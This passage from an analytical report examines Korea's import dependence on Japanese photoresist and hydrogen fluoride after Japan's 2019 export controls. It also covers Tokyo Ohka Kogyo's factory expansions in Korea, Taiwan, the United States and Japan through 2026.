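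### The dependence figures and their flaw

The usual measure of Korea's progress is its dependence on Japan, meaning Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports. It stood at 77.4 percent in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and the latest published figure is for 2024:

| Period | Japan's share of resist imports | Source |
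|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.2% | SemiMedia |
| January to June 2019 | 92% | Moon |
| July to November 2019 | 85% | Moon |
| 2019, full year | 88.3% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2022 | 77.4% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2024 | 65.4% | SemiMedia |

The last figure in the table, from SemiMedia, is the least certain. Tsai and Li, citing customs data, wrote that Japan still supplied about 95 percent of Korea's semiconductor photoresist in 2024. SemiMedia did not define its category, so the two figures may cover different products. If they do, Korea's dependence on Japan for chipmaking resist has fallen much less than the table suggests.

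Japan's photoresist sales to Korea rose at first, even as its share fell. Korea imported $328 million of Japanese photoresist in 2020, more than before the controls, and $367 million in 2021, according to Park, Jung and Moon, in *Only Brief Success in Self-Reliance of Materials, Parts, and Equipment*. Tonnage later declined, with semiconductor resist from Japan falling from 993 tons in 2020 to 669 tons in 2023, according to Tsai and Li.

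Because import figures leave out resist made in Korea, they cannot show whether chipmakers have changed supplier. Suppose, in an invented example, that Korean chipmakers use $100 million of resist a year. They buy $80 million from a Japanese firm's factory in Japan and $20 million from American and European firms. The first row of the table shows this starting point, and each of the other rows shows one change from it, in millions of dollars:

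| Invented case | Imports from Japan | Japanese firm's output in Korea | Imports from elsewhere | Korean firm's output | Dependence on Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Japanese firm moves $60 million of output to Korea | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Korean firm takes $10 million of sales from American and European firms | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 89% |

When the Japanese firm moves production, measured dependence drops from 80 to 50 percent without localization, even though the firm still supplies $80 million of the $100 million. Localization can also raise measured dependence. When a Korean firm wins customers from American and European suppliers, dependence rises because total imports shrink but imports from Japan do not.

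Murashige, a bank analyst, writes that TOK began making EUV resist in Korea in 2021. TOK itself is not the source of this claim, but it is the clearest evidence that a Japanese firm moved some production of the controlled resist to Korea. Cheng (2026) reports in *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea to bolster semiconductor supply chain* that TOK has finished another Korean plant, at Pyeongtaek, so the figure may fall further.

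Purchases from Belgium also lowered the figure, but they cost more. In 2023 Jeong In-gyo, a trade economist at Inha University, told The Asia Business Daily that Korea had rerouted its imports of the three controlled materials or changed where it bought them, rather than fully replacing them with domestic products. Jeong roughly estimated that Korean buyers were paying 110 or 120 won for what would otherwise have cost 100.

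### Why hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace

Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride fared much worse than the resist makers. Japan's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 32.2 percent in 2019 to 7.7 percent in 2022. Korea bought $8.3 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking in 2022, 87.6 percent less than in 2018. The Korean firm Soulbrain was mass-producing an ultra-pure liquid form by early 2020, and SK Materials began making the gas that June. Soulbrain's sales roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, to about 1 trillion won.

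Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound, so a new supplier mainly has to purify it, and can measure the purity before a customer tries the product. Murashige notes that Soulbrain reportedly reached 99.9999999999 percent, the level that Japan's Stella Chemifa advertises. A resist maker has no equivalent number to aim for and must find a mixture that balances resolution, roughness and sensitivity for a particular customer's layer. For EUV, it also needs time on someone else's machine to test the mixture.

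The controls also put more pressure on buyers of hydrogen fluoride than on buyers of photoresist, because chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride throughout their factories, while most of the resist they used was exempt from individual licensing. Murashige adds that resist makers could supply Korea from factories outside Japan, and argues that hydrogen fluoride makers might have kept more of their sales with factories abroad. He expected little of the lost trade to return after Japan relaxed the rules, because chipmakers' reluctance to change a material that works, which had protected Japanese suppliers before 2019, now protected Korean ones.

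Korea only partly localized hydrogen fluoride production. SemiMedia reported in 2025 that Japan still dominated the dry form used for advanced chips. Korean producers also rely on imported raw material, about 90 percent of it from China, according to Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026). Borecraft is a minor source and the exact share is uncertain, but Murashige also describes a dependence on China for fluorite, the mineral used to make fluorine chemicals.

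In August 2019 Citigroup analyst Atsushi Ikeda told the Taipei Times that newcomers would not catch up with Japanese suppliers of the controlled materials because "the accumulation is just too big for new players." Soulbrain disproved this within months for much of the hydrogen fluoride market. Dongjin was supplying EUV resist to a memory maker about three years after starting work on it in earnest, faster than many expected, but the three Japanese leaders still had at least 90% of the market in 2025. Dongjin had already been making resist for 30 years by 2019, so its success is consistent with Ikeda's view that accumulated experience decides who can compete.

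## TOK's expansion in Korea, Taiwan and the United States, 2021 to 2026

TOK continued to expand in South Korea while Korean firms were trying to replace Japanese photoresist. Between March 2025 and September 2026, it completed a product inspection building at Incheon and a building at Pyeongtaek that is almost certainly for high-purity chemicals. Neither is for making resist. TOK plans a new Korean resist plant for 2030, but its largest resist project of these years was in Japan.

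| Korean project | Purpose | Cost | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection building, Incheon | Testing products | Not stated | Finished in March 2025 |
| Phase 1, Pyeongtaek | High-purity chemicals | About ¥12 billion | Building finished in September 2026, production due in the second half of 2027 |
| New resist plant | Resist for chip packaging | ¥20 billion | Planned for 2030 |

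### Pyeongtaek and Incheon

TOK originally planned to build a photoresist plant in Pyeongtaek. In April 2023 its president, Noriaki Taneichi, signed an agreement with Kim Dong-yeon, the governor of Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. The Asia Business Daily reported that TOK would invest 101 billion won by 2027 in the plant, which would occupy 55,560 square metres of industrial land and create about 70 jobs.

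In February 2024, TOK announced the purchase of the land for about ¥3.1 billion. At the time, it planned to start building the factory in 2027 and open it in 2028, but had not decided how large it would be, according to the electronics trade publication AEI (2024).

In August 2025 TOK brought construction of its Pyeongtaek plant forward by about two years and changed which product it would make first. Phase 1 would be a high-purity chemicals building with warehouses, costing about ¥12 billion. TOK expected to start operating it in the second half of 2027, according to its *Notice Regarding Construction of New Pyeongtaek Plant in Korean Subsidiary*. TOK would only consider adding capacity for "electronic functional materials", its category for resist and related products, as it assessed Korean demand.

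TOK's high-purity chemicals brought in ¥109.4 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the ¥124.7 billion from electronic functional materials, which include resist. TOKAM had been selling these chemicals in Korea but making only resist, so Pyeongtaek appears to be TOK's first factory for them in the country. Chipmakers use much more thinner and developer than resist, so it is more worthwhile to produce them nearby. Dongjin Semichem is building its plant for thinners in Texas for a similar reason.

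Korean reports continued to describe Pyeongtaek as at least partly a resist plant. When TOK broke ground on 20 August 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dongyeon Embarks on 70-Day "On-Site Tour for the Livelihood Economy"* reported that the 101 billion won would pay for both chemical and resist facilities. In September 2026, that amount was worth $73.1 million, or roughly ¥11 billion, which is close to TOK's budget for phase 1 alone and suggests that the money would not cover both.

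Cheng reported that TOK held a completion ceremony on 15 September 2026 for a 101 billion won plant at its Pyeongtaek site. The plant is almost certainly the phase 1 building, the only Pyeongtaek project listed in TOK's March 2026 securities report. According to TOK's published schedule, production will start in the second half of 2027, which leaves time for TOK to install equipment and for customers to qualify the products. Phase 1 will not make resist, so it will not lower Japan's share of Korea's resist imports.

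The resist plant planned for 2030 could lower that share. TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025) cites a November 2025 Nikkei report, attributed to Taneichi, that TOK would spend ¥20 billion on the plant and raise its Korean production capacity three- to fourfold. Nikkei described the plant as separate from the ¥12 billion chemicals building, but it may be built on the same Pyeongtaek site, since the phase 1 building covers only about 11 percent of the land. TOK did not list the plant among its major construction projects in March 2026, so it had probably not yet committed the money.

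The new plant would supply Samsung and SK hynix with resist for packaging, the stage when manufacturers connect finished chips to one another and enclose them. Packaging needs thick films of resist and much coarser patterns than those printed with EUV light. Even a fourfold increase in capacity would therefore do little to secure Korea's supply of EUV resist, the type Japan restricted in 2019.

TOK has made smaller additions at Incheon since it doubled the plant's resist capacity. AEI reported in March 2024 that TOKAM was increasing its capacity again, but gave no figures. TOK completed an inspection building there a year later. It had opened a similar one at Koriyama in July 2022 to improve product quality and make inspection more efficient.

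### Taiwan

TOK's sales through its Taiwanese subsidiary more than doubled between 2018 and 2025, although it announced no new factory there.

| Subsidiary | Sales, 2018 | Sales, 2025 | Employees, 2018 | Employees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOKAM | ¥12.5 billion | ¥33.1 billion | 121 | 178 |
| TOK Taiwan | ¥39.5 billion | ¥86.5 billion | 175 | 202 |
| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo America | ¥12.6 billion | Under ¥23.7 billion | 113 | 151 |

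The 2025 figures come from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's securities report. It gives no sales figure for the American subsidiary, which implies that the subsidiary brought in less than 10 percent of the group's ¥237.0 billion in sales. A weaker yen accounts for some of the growth in all three.

TSMC's purchases from TOK rose from ¥24.6 billion in 2018 to ¥79.6 billion in 2025, when they made up 33.6 percent of the group's sales. TOK Taiwan makes resist for chips, and high-purity chemicals for chips, displays and packaging. TOK's company history lists no expansion of the Tongluo plant after the second factory of November 2016. TOK may have added machines inside the existing buildings, but TOK Taiwan's workforce grew by only 15 percent while its sales rose by 119 percent. TOK Taiwan also resells products from Japan, so imports probably met part of the extra demand.

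TSMC has tried to draw resist makers to Taiwan by lending them exposure machines, which they need to test their products. TSMC said on its sustainability website that few suppliers were willing to set up production lines on the island because the machines are so expensive. Dongjin Semichem had the same problem in Korea, where it relied on Samsung's EUV line.

Under this scheme, a supplier opened Taiwan's first EUV resist plant in 2021. TSMC reported that local production cut the production cycle from 28 days to 17. By April 2022 the plant had made more than 1,000 bottles of resist, which TSMC valued at over NT$100 million, or roughly NT$100,000 a bottle. Air freight costs little compared with that price, so TSMC probably benefited more from saving 11 days than from cheaper transport.

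TSMC did not name the supplier. It was probably not TOK, which had been making resist at Tongluo since 2014 and lists no new Taiwanese factory for 2021. TOK could have borrowed a machine for its existing plant, but there is no public evidence that it did. Shin-Etsu is a more likely candidate because it makes resist at Douliu, in Yunlin County. The supplier cannot have been JSR, which had no resist factory in Taiwan at the time.

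JSR is now following its two rivals into Taiwan, where it set up a joint venture in April 2026 with two local companies, Wah Lee Industrial and LCY Chemical, to build a resist plant in Yunlin that could open as early as 2028. JSR acted on a direct request from TSMC, according to a Taiwanese magazine cited in Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. Nikkei put the investment at tens of millions of dollars, according to TrendForce's *JSR Reportedly Plans First Taiwan Production Plant to Supply Advanced EUV Photoresists* (2026).

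For JSR, the main benefit of being close to TSMC is faster development. Each new generation of chips requires hundreds of test cycles between the resist maker and the chipmaker, Tom's Hardware reported. JSR had been shipping samples from Japan, the United States and Belgium, which added weeks to each cycle. The companies must run many of these tests in parallel, but if even ten had to run in sequence, with two weeks of shipping for each, shipping alone would take 20 weeks. A supplier with a plant near TSMC could use that time to refine its resist and might qualify it first. TOK has had this advantage over JSR in Taiwan for more than a decade.

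Fujifilm, another Japanese supplier of chip materials, has also completed a plant in Taiwan. It will combine research, manufacturing and logistics when it opens in April 2027, according to Evertiq's *Fujifilm completes new advanced semiconductor materials plant in Taiwan* (2026).

### The United States

TOK has announced no new American factory since 2019. Its plant in Oregon still makes i-line resist and high-purity chemicals. TOK completed the newest production building that it lists there, a plant for stripping solution, in April 2009. The American subsidiary employed a third more people in 2025 than in 2018, and TOK may have finished the expansion of chemical capacity under way in Oregon in 2018. Neither is evidence that TOK makes ArF or EUV resist in the United States, so American chipmakers that use its advanced resists depend on its factories in Asia.

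In May 2022 TOK set up a company, TOKCCAZ, in Phoenix, Arizona, a state where both TSMC and Intel have built chip factories. TOK says TOKCCAZ sells resist and high-purity chemicals, and lists no factory for it.

TOK controls TOKCCAZ, since it consolidates the company in its accounts, but its securities report does not disclose its stake or name any partner. The name suggests that the partner is Chang Chun, the Taiwanese group with which TOK founded TOK Taiwan. Chang Chun's Arizona subsidiary calls itself CCAZ and planned to start supplying chip factories from a new site at Casa Grande in 2024, according to the business magazine Area Development. Neither company has publicly confirmed the connection. If Chang Chun is the partner, TOKCCAZ may be selling some chemicals that Chang Chun makes in Arizona.

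TOK has added to its research in the United States. In April 2026 it announced a new centre in Union City, California, for US-JOINT, a group of 12 Japanese and American materials and equipment makers that develops chip packaging. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *U.S.–Japanese Consortium "US-JOINT"* (2026) describes the centre as a site for research and development, not production.

### Koriyama

TOK is making its main investment in advanced resist at Koriyama. In August 2023 it decided to spend more than ¥20 billion on a new building there, which it planned to start operating in the second half of 2026. TOK said the building would be the largest photoresist factory in Japan and would have automated production lines. It did not specify how much of the output would be EUV resist.

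At the end of 2025 TOK listed only two major construction projects, Koriyama at ¥20 billion and Pyeongtaek at ¥12 billion. It had already paid ¥12.6 billion for Koriyama and ¥3.7 billion for Pyeongtaek. Only Koriyama would add resist capacity, so TOK was increasing its reliance on a site it already used for its most advanced products.

This concentration caused alarm on 20 April 2026, when a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The Chinese news site ijiwei reported that TOK had shut down the whole Koriyama plant and would need four to six weeks to inspect it. TrendForce's *Kioxia, TEL and Photoresist Makers in Focus After Magnitude 7.7 Japan Earthquake* (2026) repeated the claim, along with an estimate that the plant held about 25 percent of the world's capacity for advanced resist.

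TOK contradicted the report in its *Response to the earthquake that occurred on April 20 in Tohoku, Japan* (2026), saying that it had found no damage to Koriyama's buildings or equipment and that the plant was operating as usual. TOK had an interest in reassuring customers, but it also had direct knowledge of the plant, and it would have had difficulty hiding a stoppage of several weeks from those customers. The capacity estimate is also doubtful, because it is almost the same as TOK's 24.7 percent share of the world market for chip photoresist, which includes older types and the output of all its factories.

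If Koriyama stopped production, TOK would find it difficult to make up the lost output elsewhere. The Oregon plant makes only i-line resist, and the planned Korean plant is for packaging. Incheon may be able to make some EUV resist, if Murashige is right that production began there in 2021, but a chipmaker would normally have to qualify resist from a different factory before using it.

### Why TOK expanded

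TOK gives its customers as the main reason for its Korean investments. Taneichi said in 2023 that TOK had chosen Pyeongtaek because leading chipmakers were gathered there, and that it wanted to expand its Korean business. In its 2025 notice, TOK also cited growing demand and its aim of building a "robust supply chain". According to the securities report, this means responding quickly to market changes, securing raw materials and choosing the best site for each product.

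Much of the growth in demand comes from AI. AI processors draw their data from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips joined by tiny metal bumps. Making it requires advanced resist for the circuits in each chip and packaging resist for the bumps. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Integrated Report 2024* (2025) claims a high market share in materials for this memory, which Samsung and SK hynix both produce. Chiang's *Tokyo Ohka ramps up South Korea investment for advanced chip materials* (December 2025) links generative AI to TOK's plans to speed up its investment in Korea.

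The company's results support this explanation. Sales rose 17.9 percent to a record in 2025, and in February 2026 TOK raised its 2027 sales target from ¥270 billion to ¥295 billion. It attributed the increase to stronger-than-expected demand from generative AI and to the weak yen.

Japan's 2019 export controls explain little of what TOK has built in Korea since 2021. They did not cover the thinners, developers and similar chemicals that TOK sells alongside resist, or the longer-wavelength resists used in packaging. TOK also put its new EUV capacity at Koriyama, in Japan, although it would have had more reason to choose Korea if its main aim had been to protect Korean customers from another round of licensing.

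TOK has also built near its customers where Japan's controls on exports to Korea were irrelevant. It opened Tongluo five years before the dispute. More recently, it built a second site for high-purity chemicals in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, because chip production was growing in the region, according to its *Notice Regarding the Commencement of Operations at the Aso Kumamoto Site*. The controls did not matter there because a factory in Japan needs no export licence to supply Japanese chip plants.

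The best evidence that the export controls mattered is Murashige's report of EUV resist production at Incheon in 2021, when exporters still could not use bulk licences as freely as before 2019. But that move may have had a commercial motive, since Samsung was using more EUV resist at the time. Political risk does influence the wider industry. At the opening of a research centre in Taiwan in April 2026, JSR's chief executive, Tetsuro Hori, named geopolitics and customers' requirements as major reasons for producing locally.

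Japan's 2019 export controls had a clearer effect on Korea's efforts to attract TOK. Governor Kim travelled to TOK's headquarters in Kawasaki to sign the 2023 agreement, less than a month after Japan made resist eligible for bulk licences again. He said the plant would help stabilize Korea's chip supply chain, and the province promised administrative support. The Asia Business Daily argued that more production in Korea would still be valuable because of future geopolitical risks. So far, however, the agreement has brought Korea a factory for chemicals that the controls did not restrict.
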